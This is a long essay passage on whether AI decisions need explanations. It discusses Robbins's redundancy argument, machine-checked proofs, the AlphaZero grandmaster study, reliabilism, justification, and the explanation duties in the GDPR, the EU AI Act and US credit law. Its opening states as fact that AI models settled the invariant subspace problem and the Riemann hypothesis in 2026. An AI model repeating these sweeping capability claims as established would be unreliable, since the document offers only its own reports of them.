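The invariant subspace problem takes more work to check. Spinning a globe moves most of its points but leaves the line through its poles in place. Mathematicians call such a line an invariant subspace, and planes and their higher-dimensional relatives can be invariant too. The problem is whether every reasonably well-behaved linear transformation of a Hilbert space has an invariant subspace other than the single point at the centre and the whole space. The Hilbert space here has lengths and angles, like ordinary space, but infinitely many dimensions.

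Many people had tried to answer this. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), an article on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, traces partial results back to 1954. In 2013 Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof that the answer was yes. Within days someone found a gap in the proof, which Gallardo and Cowen could not close, and they withdrew the paper. On 14 November 2026, an internal research model at Anthropic found a proof that the answer is no. The proof constructs a transformation that leaves no such part in place, by taking the limit of simpler transformations on larger and larger finite spaces. Anthropic published the five-page paper on 2 December.

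Once the proof existed, checking it was quick. The mathematician Terence Tao read it line by line on video in a little over an hour and accepted it (Lausson, *Le « Mozart des maths » a tenté une expérience*, 2026). Anthropic also published a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. The auditing site Go Check Yourself rebuilt this 3,753-line version, and three separate proof checkers accepted it (*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, 2026).

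A machine-checked proof gives even people who can't follow it good grounds for believing the theorem. The extreme case is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for over 160 years. The AI model Claude proved it in November 2026, in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Six checkers accepted the proof, but nobody can explain why it works, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026).

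People still have to check that the computer proved the right theorem. Novaknown mentions a batch of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI, about 38 of which did not state the theorem claimed in the accompanying paper. For the invariant subspace proof, Go Check Yourself unpacked every definition in the formal statement and confirmed that it expressed the original problem. The auditors also deleted the condition that the subspace must be "closed". The theorem is false without this condition, and the proof stopped working, as it should. Reading a statement this carefully takes expertise, but much less than finding the proof or even following it.

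In mathematics, people can check reasons that they couldn't produce themselves. A program made of hand-coded rules could list every possible Lean proof in order of length and test each one. In principle it would find the right proof, but the search would take too long to be practical, so such rules would make machine learning redundant only in theory.

Robbins would answer that people who can verify an output don't need an explanation, so the catch-22 never arises. This works for the factoring problem, where it doesn't matter how anyone found 89. It works less well for proofs, because a proof consists of reasons. If the model had answered the invariant subspace problem with only "no", mathematicians would have learned almost nothing. Robbins also describes a chess player who makes the best move only because it makes the board look balanced. The move is good, but it's no reason to trust the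 player's advice next time. A proof checker removes this worry because it tests each proof separately, so nobody has to trust the person or model that wrote it.

He can fairly add that his argument was about high-stakes decisions, and that a mistaken theorem doesn't put anyone in prison. But some high-stakes decisions also have answers that are easier to check than to find. Suppose a hospital is planning radiation treatment for a tumour near the spine. The doctors require at least 60 units of radiation in the tumour and at most 45 in the spinal cord. A plan sets the angle and strength of a few hundred beams, and a program can calculate how much radiation each organ would receive from any plan. The doctors know all the considerations and limits, but they don't know from these where to point the beams. An ordinary search program might find a good plan, in which case machine learning would be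 redundant after all. The hospital has to find out by trying, because the doctors' ability to check plans doesn't show whether ordinary search can find a good one. The same goes for software that an AI writes along with a proof that it works.

Loan and bail decisions have no equivalent of a proof checker. No calculation on an applicant's file shows that refusing her was correct, so an officer who reads the reasons for the refusal still has to weigh them. The difference in difficulty between checking an answer and finding one is therefore much smaller for these decisions than in mathematics, and the objection weakens Robbins's argument less.

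### One file or a million

A bank might want machine learning even if the model learned nothing that its loan officers didn't already know, because an officer who can judge any single application doesn't have time to judge all of them. At five minutes each, a million applications would take one person about 83,000 hours, or 52 years of full-time work at 1,600 hours a year.

This objection is weak by itself, because hand-coded rules are just as fast. Scale matters when combined with Buijsman's point. If the officers can judge applications but can't write down how, the bank can't automate their judgment with rules, but it can train a model on a few thousand of their decisions and use it for the remaining applications.

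Somebody must then check the model's reasons. Reading an explanation might take one minute instead of five, which reduces 52 years of work to about ten. The bank could check a random 1 percent, or 10,000 explanations, in roughly 170 hours. If 1 percent of its million decisions rested on a bad reason, the sample would contain about 100 of them, enough to show that something was wrong with the model. But about 9,900 other people would have received badly reasoned decisions that nobody checked. Robbins's standard requires that a person can overrule each decision, so by that standard those applicants would have had no protection. If the bank reads every explanation, it loses much of the speed it wanted.

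Robbins's card fraud example avoids this problem, because each customer knows whether they made the purchase and can check an alarm in a few seconds. Robbins seems right that such alarms need no explanation. But none of these customers could write a rule for detecting fraud across millions of accounts, so the ability to check one case can have little to do with the ability to decide all of them.

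### What four chess champions learned from AlphaZero

His reply about eye colour assumes that people can learn what an AI has discovered and then stop using the AI. An experiment with the chess program AlphaZero, which became far stronger than any human by playing against itself, gives some idea of how well people can learn from an AI. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside the program for ideas that human players don't have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

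To find the ideas, the researchers started from the long list of numbers, z, that AlphaZero's neural network produces for each chess position. They treated a concept as another list, v, that gives a weight to each number in z. For a given position, they took the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred and some worse sequences that it had considered. They then looked for the v with the smallest total weight for which v · z is at least as high at every step of the preferred sequence as at the same step of the worse ones. This makes v · z a kind of score that rises when AlphaZero's plan is going well. Keeping the total weight small makes most of the entries in v zero, which removes whatever is irrelevant.

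The researchers first tried teaching each concept they had found to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the finished program. They showed it some positions that involved the concept and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6 percent of the concepts. They then dropped 27.1 percent of the rest because these could be described about as well using human games as using AlphaZero's.

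Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were, and a solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
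| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four grandmasters improved, and their combined score rose from 25 percent to 47 percent. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. This is encouraging but not strong evidence. If we leave out the three ties, ten flips of a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as eight to two about one time in nine. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's moves. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept, and acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty and that the players may just have learned to look for stranger moves.

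One puzzle illustrates what there was to learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further, to a square where Black could chase it away with a pawn, and only then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. This seemingly pointless detour lures the pawn forward and exposes Black's king, so White can sacrifice the queen a few moves later and come out ahead. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would lose.

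If the improvement is real, it supports Robbins on one point, since the grandmasters could use what they had learned without AlphaZero. But they still missed more than half of the new puzzles, so anyone who wanted the best move would have kept using the program. Nobody could have turned the lessons into rules either, because the method produces no written description of a concept, and Schut and colleagues warn that their own descriptions may not capture one fully. The grandmasters learned from examples and ended up with better judgment, which is what Buijsman would expect. A sentence like "this eye colour is a sign of the disease" is easy for a doctor to pass on or a programmer to make into a rule, but much of what a model learns may be harder to state, like the bishop's detour.

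Chess is also a favourable case because the pupils were among the best players alive and could check their answers. The rules of chess stay the same, whereas borrowers change. A bank that had learned everything it could from its model in 2026 might find after a recession that some of the lessons no longer held, and would have to go back to the data to learn new ones.

### A test to run on old cases

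An organisation can test whether the redundancy argument applies to one of its decisions by trying to do what it should be able to do according to step 4. It needs a few hundred past cases, preferably with known outcomes, and the people who would check the AI's reasons.

1. **Have them write the rules.** They should include every limit and weight, and should not look at what any model has learned. Then they decide the old cases one by one, without using the rules. Two loan officers might agree with each other on 170 cases out of 200. If the rules agree with each of them about as often, the officers have managed to write down how they judge. If the rules also predict the known outcomes about as well as a learned model does, the argument holds and the organisation can do without machine learning. Some decisions don't even need the trial. A city that gives a free bus pass to every resident over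 65 has its rule already.
2. **If the rules fall short, find out what they lack.** It may be weights, limits or a few considerations that people can name once they see them. In that case, the organisation can learn these from data in a form that people can read, such as a points table. If this predicts about as well as the opaque model, the argument removes only the opaque model. The bank with five approved considerations and 7,776 possible tables is in this position.
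3. **If a readable model falls short too, see whether people can still check the results.** They may be able to judge each reason as it comes up, as the officer did with the savings club, or to verify each answer, as mathematicians can with a proof. Then the argument fails, because people can check what the AI does but can't replace it.

Failing at the third stage doesn't make an opaque model acceptable. The bank might still have no explanation faithful enough to check, or no time to check it. And if people can't judge the reasons at all, like the viewers of Robbins's painting machine, they have no knowledge that could make the AI redundant. Whether an opaque model is acceptable then depends on whether the decision needs reasons.

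## Deciding which decisions need reasons

Before an organisation tries to explain or replace an opaque model, it should ask whether the decision needs reasons. If it doesn't, testing the model is enough, as it is for a bank's fraud alarms. Robbins holds that the decision determines whether reasons are needed, and he thinks most high-stakes decisions need them. Several philosophers would exempt many of those decisions because they take the reliability view, which is that people may use an accurate, well-tested system even if nobody can explain its outputs.

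### Aspirin, lithium and accuracy

The philosopher Alex John London made this case for medicine in 2019, using two drugs that Buijsman discusses. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain. They had good grounds, because patients improved. Persuasive theories, by contrast, have sometimes led doctors to harm people. Surgeons treating women with breast cancer used to remove far more than the tumour, believing this would stop the cancer from returning, until trials showed that smaller operations worked as well. London concludes that hospitals should choose AI systems based on tests and use each one only for the task on which it did well.

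On this view, insisting on explanations can lead to deaths. Suppose 1,000 of the people a hospital screens have cancer, and an opaque model would find 900 of them while an interpretable one would find 860. If the hospital picks the interpretable model, it misses 40 more cancers, and those patients may not think clearer reasoning justifies that. In *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard respond to the charge that such a choice is a "lethal prejudice" by pointing out that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate opaque ones. This matters even if the only goal is to save lives, because a model can't help patients if doctors ignore it.

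Buijsman objects instead that aspirin is a treatment, while a diagnosis is a decision. A doctor who can't say how aspirin works can still say why she is prescribing it: the patient has a headache and no stomach ulcer, and aspirin has helped people like him. An opaque model that makes diagnoses takes over the part of her work that she could give reasons for.

This reply only partly succeeds. The doctor could say that the model was right in 94 percent of tests, which is much the same kind of reason as a drug trial provides, but she would have to give every patient that same reason. She knows that an ulcer is a reason not to prescribe aspirin, but she may not know whether a scar from an old operation has caused the model to make a mistake.

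### Trusting a result and acting on it

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend the reliability view with a theory called computational reliabilism. Under this theory, people have good grounds for believing a system's results if the process behind them yields trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is an imaginary program, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses. If dose-AI is reliable, hospital staff can believe that a dose is right even if they can't retrace the calculation.

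The theory therefore needs an account of what makes a program reliable, and Durán and Jongsma give four kinds of evidence. Developers can compare the program's answers with known solutions and experimental data. They can check whether a result reflects something real or is only a by-product of how they built the model. They can look at how well similar methods have worked before. Experts can also judge whether the program makes sense, which rules out some programs that do well in tests. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman 2026) gives the example of a program that scores people's criminality from photographs of their faces. Experts would reject it even if its scores looked accurate, because they know that the shape of a face is not a reliable sign of criminality.

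A program can also be more reliable in one place than another. Durán and Jongsma mention that the reliability of Watson for Oncology, a system that recommends cancer treatments, differed between a New York cancer centre and a hospital in Copenhagen. A hospital that relies on test results from elsewhere may therefore misjudge how reliable a program is for its own patients.

They also argue that explanations can't replace this kind of evidence. If a second program produces a heat map to explain what the first one did, the doctor needs a reason to believe the second program, and if that reason comes from a third, the doctor needs a reason to believe that one too. Buijsman answers that this regress stops as soon as people can check an explanation directly, as the bank can when it reruns its network with a different level of debt. A points table avoids the regress because it needs no second program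 to explain it. Durán and Jongsma suspect that restricting AI to interpretable models would defeat the purpose of using it, but that depends on how much accuracy those models lose.

They conclude, more modestly than their paper's title might suggest, that reliability gives a doctor grounds for believing a result, but not yet for acting on it. Suppose a reliable program predicts that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately to be safe. Others, also wanting to be safe, would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become infected. The prediction can't settle which of them is right. A doctor has to weigh the two risks, and can explain that choice to the parents without explaining the program.

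The same division exists in the loan example, but it helps the applicant less. Someone at the bank can explain why it refuses everyone whose estimated risk is above 10 percent, but nobody can tell her why the network estimated hers at 13 percent.

### Finding bias from the outside

People also want explanations so that they can detect discrimination. The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that they can do this without understanding the model, by examining its results and the data it learned from. For example, the bank could run its network on 10,000 old loans that the borrowers repaid, half of them to people under 25. If the network would have refused 900 of the 5,000 younger borrowers and 300 of the 5,000 older ones, it wrongly refuses young people three times as often. The bank can then try to correct this and repeat the test to see whether it succeeded. Da Silva notes in *Explainability,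 Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* that researchers have already found biases in medical AI that nobody could explain.

This is a strong point for the reliability view, since comparing thousands of results can reveal a bias that no single explanation would show. But only someone with access to those results can make the comparison, and a refused applicant has only her own. Buijsman adds that such tests may not catch every problem, and Krishnan herself counts interpretability as one tool among many against discrimination.

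She also considers disagreements between a person and a model. She thinks it helps to know which facts each used, which people can find out by testing the model. If an officer and a network reach the same answer from different facts, for instance, each has some independent support. Buijsman doubts that this is enough when they use the same facts and reach opposite answers. Two officers in that position would ask each other why, but an officer can't ask the network, and its average accuracy doesn't show which of them is wrong this time.

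Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, also focuses on results, but for different reasons. She agrees that people have good motives for wanting explanations, such as checking that a decision is fair and planning what to do next, but doubts that automated systems can give the explanations they want. If a bank tells an applicant that her lack of a long loan history counted against her, the applicant may ask why it matters. A long history might show that someone uses credit responsibly, or it might only correlate with being well off, which would be a less fair basis for refusing her. To find out, she needs the reason for using the criterion, but a program has no reasons of its own, and Taylor compares asking it for them to asking a cloud to explain why it rained.

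Taylor therefore recommends judging automated systems by what they do, such as whether they consistently favour the rich. People at the bank could sometimes say why they allowed a criterion, but she observes that organisations often keep those reasons secret too. She also admits that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would protect people's control over their own lives, which matters most to philosophers who think people are entitled to reasons.

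### Reasons owed even by an accurate system

Suppose a criminal court replaced hearings with a program that convicted fewer innocent people than juries do, but the accused could not speak and nobody could say why the program had found them guilty. Many people would still object. The philosophers Denise Meyerson and Catriona Mackenzie, whom Buijsman quotes, hold that defendants should be able to present evidence even when the court could reach the right result without it. Several others make a similar claim about automated decisions.

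Kate Vredenburgh bases the case for giving reasons on a right to informed self-advocacy, meaning people's ability to represent their own interests to institutions that make decisions about them. People need reasons both to prepare for a decision and to challenge it afterwards. A woman who knows how a bank treats debt can pay some off before she applies. If the bank refuses her and explains why, she can notice that it counted a bill she has already paid as unpaid, and demand a correction. She can't do either without reasons, even if the bank rarely makes mistakes.

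Bram Vaassen's argument is about autonomy, people's ability to shape their lives according to their own goals. Opacity can restrict this even for someone who is never refused by a system. Suppose a man wants to leave a secure job to start a business and also hopes to buy a flat. If he knew that the change would rule out a mortgage for two years, he could decide which he wanted more. Without knowing how lenders' models treat the change, he may give up the business even though he could have started it and still got a mortgage.

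Seth Lazar's concern is power. AI systems create new ways for some people to have power over others and strengthen existing ones, and in a democracy such power has to be legitimate. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* describes the resulting requirement that those who authorise the power be able to determine that its holders use it legitimately and with proper authority. This means that people other than those directly affected by a decision may also need reasons for it. A voter who has never claimed benefits has an interest in knowing how a welfare office decides who gets them, even if every claimant is content. Good results are also not enough, because people can be treated well by a power they cannot control.

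These arguments don't always require an explanation of every output. Buijsman considers frameworks under which an organisation would publish what its system is for, what it optimises, how accurate and biased it is, and how well human oversight works. With that information, people could campaign against a whole system or plan around it. Voters might need little more to judge the welfare office. But average error rates don't much help a claimant who thinks the office has misjudged her case.

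Cheon thinks other duties can outweigh the duty to explain, and gives examples besides accuracy in medicine. In an emergency, there may be no time for a detailed explanation. Explaining a hiring decision fully might reveal private information about an applicant. An interpretable model might even be less fair than an opaque one, if its few simple criteria stand in for race or gender. In Cheon's view, a trade-off is ethically legitimate only if the people affected accept or consent to it, which would be hard to arrange for a million loan applicants.

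### Why good outcomes also depend on reasons

Buijsman's main argument in 2026 is aimed at people who care only about outcomes, who may find none of this persuasive. A hospital or bank can learn from tests how often a model is right, but the people affected live with the final decision. Usually an employee considers the model's advice first, and may follow bad advice or overrule good advice, as experiments have repeatedly found. A complaint, appeal or investigation may follow the decision, and these work better when people know the reasons for it.

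Some complaints require only access to the data. If the bank has the wrong income on file, the applicant can correct it once she sees the record. Other complaints are about the reasoning. She may agree that she moved five months ago but object to the bank treating the move as a sign of trouble, because her employer transferred her. She can only make that argument if she knows that the move counted against her.

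Invented figures show how this could reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose that each year an opaque network would refuse 6,000 reliable borrowers and a points table 7,000, and that both would approve the same number of unreliable ones. People refused by the network have little to base an appeal on, so appeals correct only 5 percent of its wrong refusals, or 300, leaving 5,700. Appeals correct 30 percent of the table's, or 2,100, leaving 4,900. The table is less accurate, but it leads to better decisions after appeals. This would be true whenever appeals corrected more than about 19 percent of the table's wrong refusals, assuming they didn't also overturn too many correct ones.

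Reasons may also help an organisation prevent future mistakes. Buijsman mentions that Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the motorway. Anyone could guess the cause of that error, since both are round and a similar colour, but subtler errors are harder to diagnose from the outside. He concedes that the hope of targeted repairs may be partly wishful thinking, because developers who know the cause of an error often still can't do better than retrain the network on different data. Researchers can now find and adjust the parts of some networks that produce a particular behaviour, but the adjustments don't always have the intended effect.

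Buijsman acknowledges that if an opaque system still leads to better final results, after all the difficulties with employees and appeals, a concern for outcomes gives no reason to reject it. He prefers to give opaque models supporting roles, so that people can explain the decision without referring to the model. He also acknowledges that most current explanation methods have done little to improve people's decisions. His argument therefore doesn't prove that explanations are worth having in a particular case, but it does mean that an organisation comparing two models should count the mistakes that remain after appeals, which hardly any published accuracy figure measures.

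In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote takes a similarly practical view of medicine. He sees opacity as a problem insofar as it makes it harder to ensure that a model works on new patients, or for clinicians and models to make good decisions together. If a hospital can achieve both with an opaque model, this view gives it little reason to object to the opacity.

### Justifying a decision without explaining it

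In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) think that people need a justification, and that both sides have been arguing about the wrong thing. They use a distinction from philosophy between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their example, John fears he has caught a blood-borne disease, and donates blood because he knows the blood service will test it and tell him the result. His reason explains the donation but doesn't justify it, since his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk.

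An explanation of an AI's output is meant to give something like a motivating reason, and Babic and colleagues think after-the-fact methods usually fail to do this. They prefer the approach of an American appeal judge, who reads the trial judge's stated reasons and asks whether they are sound. She may suspect that the trial judge, a former prosecutor, tends to favour the police, but she doesn't try to work out what actually motivated him.

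Their main example is a program that ranks 100 patients waiting for kidneys. It puts 50 White patients, all over 50 and in poor health, ahead of 50 Black patients, all aged 30 or younger and in good health. This ranking is very hard to defend, and people can see that without looking inside the program. To justify a better one, they would have to argue about need, the chance that a transplant will succeed, years of life gained, and whether race may play any part. Babic and colleagues don't want to automate that argument, because they doubt that facts about what people do or prefer can settle what is right.

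They also show that understanding a system isn't enough to make it acceptable. If a simple, fully transparent program allocated organs on sensible grounds, except that it lowered the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car, people who understood it would trust it less.

It is less clear that this position escapes the redundancy argument. If hospital staff can show from Tom's file that 57th is the right place for him, they apparently know enough to have put him there themselves. In a footnote, Babic and colleagues reply to Robbins that people may know what matters but not how much, as in the example of the bank with 7,776 possible points tables. A law school, for instance, might agree to admit students only on college grades and admission test scores, and use machine learning to find the combination that picks out the most talented.

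This answers Robbins, but a formula that combines two numbers is about as interpretable as a model can be. The example therefore supports learning from data, but gives the law school no reason to use an opaque model. Babic and colleagues favour interpretable models where developers can build them, and offer justification mainly for cases where developers can't, such as models that work from images or text.

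In those cases, an organisation could justify the system as a whole by showing that the ranking program saves more years of life than the old method and treats racial groups fairly. The redundancy argument doesn't apply to this justification, because people can judge a pattern of results without being able to rank 100 patients themselves. But Tom asked about his own place, which a defence of the program doesn't explain. If he insists on an answer about himself, a doctor has to assess his case on its merits, and then the redundancy argument applies again, at least for people whose cases someone has assessed.

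Justifications can also be rationalisations. The trial judge has to answer for the reasons he wrote down, but a network writes none, so an employee who already knows its answer has to come up with some. In close cases, finding them will be too easy. With the earlier points tables, for example, the bank could defend refusing either the woman or the man. If the network had refused the man because his address stood in for his race, the justification would hide it. Comparing results across groups might reveal this, so an organisation that relies on justifications also needs the bias tests that Krishnan recommends.

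Babic and colleagues do not say exactly when organisations owe people a justification. They think it would make no sense to demand one for each prediction of an automated trading program, but that a patient refused scarce medical care may have a right to one. For cases in between, people could apply for a justification, much as they now apply for an appeal. A bank would then not have to write a million letters, though the system would help only those who knew they could ask.

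### The charge of a double standard

Defenders of opaque models often reply that people are opaque too. A loan officer may honestly believe she refused someone because of his debts when the deciding factor was his accent. According to Durán and Jongsma, John Zerilli and colleagues reject the assumptions that AI must be more transparent than people and that anyone can effectively inspect human decisions. If society accepts doctors and judges whose thinking nobody can examine, it seems unfair to ban a more accurate program for the same fault.

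Da Silva sets out and disputes Jocelyn Maclure's reply that this argument compares a program with a person's brain when it should compare two institutions. A judge's mind may be opaque, but a court holds hearings, publishes rulings and allows appeals. Together these produce reasons the public can examine, even if one judge reasons poorly. Maclure sees nothing similar for opaque AI, and would legally require organisations to show that they can explain and justify automated decisions affecting people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities.

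Da Silva answers that medicine already has such institutions. Before a hospital uses an AI tool, the tool may have to pass clinical trials, ethics boards, a safety regulator and a review of its costs and benefits, and doctors must then follow professional standards when they use it. None of these bodies has ever needed to know exactly how a drug works. He grants that some tools escape part of this scrutiny, but thinks governments should strengthen the reviews instead of banning opaque tools. On this basis, he defends at least the lower-risk opaque tools.

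A regulator gives reasons for allowing a tool, while a court must explain one person's sentence. The regulator's reasons may be enough for a program that reads scans, because the patient mainly wants to know whether it works. Someone whom a judge keeps in jail will want reasons for that particular decision, which product testing can't provide.

Some philosophers defend a double standard. Taylor reports that Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh would require automated systems to be more transparent than people. One argument for this is scale, since a prejudiced officer may handle a few hundred applications a year while a biased network handles a million. Another is that a person's stated reasons have some use even when they are not the true ones. If an officer says that debts of 600 euros a month were too high, the next applicant with the same debts can hold her to it. Buijsman similarly argues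 that people's explanations, though imperfect, let others judge whether they agree.

On the other hand, machines are easier to test in one respect. The bank can give its network the same file twice, changing only the applicant's age, and see whether the answer changes. It can't do this with an officer, who would remember the first file. It would therefore be fair to require the same of a decision whoever makes it, but to allow different ways of meeting the requirement. For example, if a refused applicant should be able to learn what counted against her, an officer can tell her, but the bank has to build or use its network in a way that lets someone tell her.

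### Questions for sorting decisions

For each answer the model could give, an organisation should ask how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. Wrongly sending someone for a biopsy causes worry and a small wound, but wrongly sending them home could kill them. If every possible mistake is minor and easy to reverse, accuracy is enough.

Whether a decision needs reasons depends partly on what the affected person would need to contest it. A customer who remembers making a purchase can dispute a fraud flag without any information from the model. Other people may need to see the data or have a second test. Someone who could object only to how the system weighed the facts needs reasons.

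**Will anyone find out whether the answer was right?** The reliability view depends on knowing outcomes, because a model has no track record unless its predictions can be compared with them. For loans and bail, outcomes are missing for the people who were refused. For a kidney waiting list, doctors can check predictions of survival, but no later event shows who deserved to be first, so accuracy alone can't settle the ranking.

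| Decision | Harm if wrong | Needed to contest it | Later check | Reasons for each case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock a bank card | Small and brief | Memory of the purchase | Within minutes | No |
| Order a biopsy | Moderate | The biopsy result | Yes | No |
| Send a patient home | Possibly fatal | A second examination | Perhaps too late | Depends on whether follow-up can catch mistakes |
| Refuse a loan | Serious | How the bank weighed the facts | No | Yes |
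| Refuse bail | Loss of liberty | How the court weighed the facts | No | Yes |
| Rank patients for a kidney | Possibly fatal | The criteria and their application | Only in part | Yes |

A decision can be serious enough to need reasons but too urgent to wait for them. A dispatcher may have seconds to decide whether a caller's husband is in cardiac arrest, and either a mistake or a wait for an explanation could kill him. The dispatcher should act on an AI's alarm if tests show that doing so saves lives. If the alarm is wrong, the husband's family can reasonably ask for reasons afterwards, when there is time to give them.

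## Finding out what the law requires

An organisation may have a legal duty to explain a decision even if it sees no moral need to. In the European Union and the United States, these duties mostly concern what people can find out about a decision. The EU's main laws on automated decisions, American credit law and bank supervisors do not specifically require an interpretable model. But an explanation usually has to be accurate, which is hard to guarantee with an opaque model.

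### Decisions that a computer makes alone

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal effects or affect someone in a similarly significant way. One of its examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

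A 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, in a case about the credit bureau SCHUFA, made it harder for a bank to avoid the restriction on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve whatever the score suggests. According to Mondaq's *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects*, the Court held that credit scoring is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to enter into a contract. The restriction probably doesn't apply if the bank's employees examine each application properly and often depart from the score.

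The GDPR mentions a right to an explanation of a decision only in its introductory recitals, which guide courts but are not binding. A binding article entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but for years it was unclear how much that covered. Rudin complained in 2018 that nobody could tell whether an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. The EU's Court of Justice settled part of the question in February 2025.

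### What the Court of Justice counts as an explanation

The case concerned the Austrian woman whose phone company turned her down because of Dun & Bradstreet's credit evaluation. The firm had explained her score only by saying that it gave certain facts about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that she was entitled to a fuller explanation. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the firm had already done enough, so she sued again.

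An expert appointed by the new court thought she should get her data, the formula, the value the firm gave to each fact about her, and the ranges within which different facts earned the same value. To let her check this, the firm would also have to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Austrian judges asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required all of this.

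In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. They must be able to understand which of their data the firm used. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every step doesn't count. A firm can't avoid giving an explanation by saying that its calculations are too complicated. The Court added that the Austrian judges could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result.

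A counterfactual explanation can sometimes satisfy the GDPR, even though it is produced after the fact. A European bank could tell the loan applicant how much lower her existing repayments would have had to be for the loan to be approved. The bank can check this on the network itself, so the explanation is true of the procedure "actually applied". The bank would still need to tell her which of her data it used, which is hard to do concisely when the network takes 300 inputs.

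Other after-the-fact methods are riskier. The bank might train a small model to imitate the network and send applicants the small model's rules. If the two models reach the same answers from different facts, the bank is describing principles it never applied. The Court didn't set a test for how faithful an explanation must be or discuss particular methods such as LIME or SHAP, so a bank that relies on them can't be sure a judge would accept the explanations.

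With the points table, the bank could send the applicant four rows showing her own points. The table is also a formula, but the Court objected to formulas that people can't understand, and most people can understand a sum of four numbers. The GDPR doesn't oblige the bank to use the table, but it makes the table the easier model to defend.

Austrian law generally excluded access that would reveal a trade secret, and the Court also found this incompatible with the GDPR. A firm that wants to protect a secret must instead give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the person may see and may still withhold the formula.

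### The AI Act and its changing dates

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include systems for sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as assessing people's creditworthiness and certain uses in hiring, policing and the courts. They also include AI in products, such as many medical devices, that need safety approval under other EU laws.

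Three of the Act's articles concern explanations. Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system can interpret its output correctly and overrule it. Under Article 14, developers must also take account of the "interpretation tools and methods available", so lawmakers evidently expected some of them to rely on after-the-fact explanations. When an organisation bases a decision about someone on a high-risk system's output, *Article 86* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives that person a right to an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

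Unlike the GDPR's restriction on solely automated decisions, Article 86 covers decisions that a person makes with an AI's help. It applies only to the uses listed in Annex III, and only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. A loan officer who refused an applicant after consulting a network might comply by describing the network's role and giving her own reasons, even if she doesn't know how the network reached its estimate.

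The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of these duties. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the duties were due to start. Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives the amended timetable.

| Article | Main duty | Annex III uses, such as credit | AI in regulated products |
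|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Developers make the output interpretable to the organisation using it | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| 14 | People can interpret and overrule the output | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| 86 | The organisation explains its decision to the person affected | 2 August 2026 | Does not apply |

On paper, a refused applicant has had the right to an explanation since August 2026. But lawmakers postponed the article that defines which systems are high-risk. A lender could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until December 2027, so it owes nobody an explanation under the Act before then. The applicant could reply that lawmakers chose which articles to postpone and didn't include Article 86. Even if she is right, a lender that bought its model may be unable to explain much, because the developer doesn't yet have to meet the requirements of Article 13.

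### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law is older and more specific. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses someone credit must give her the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough.

Regulation B's official commentary describes a way to find the reasons in a points table. The lender compares the applicant's points in each row with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose that in the earlier example those people averaged 150 points for unpaid bills, 30 for time at their address, 60 for repayments and 55 for time with their employer. The woman had 135, 0, 60 and 80. She fell furthest below the average on time at her address, by 30 points, and then on unpaid bills, by 15, so the bank would give her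 those two reasons.

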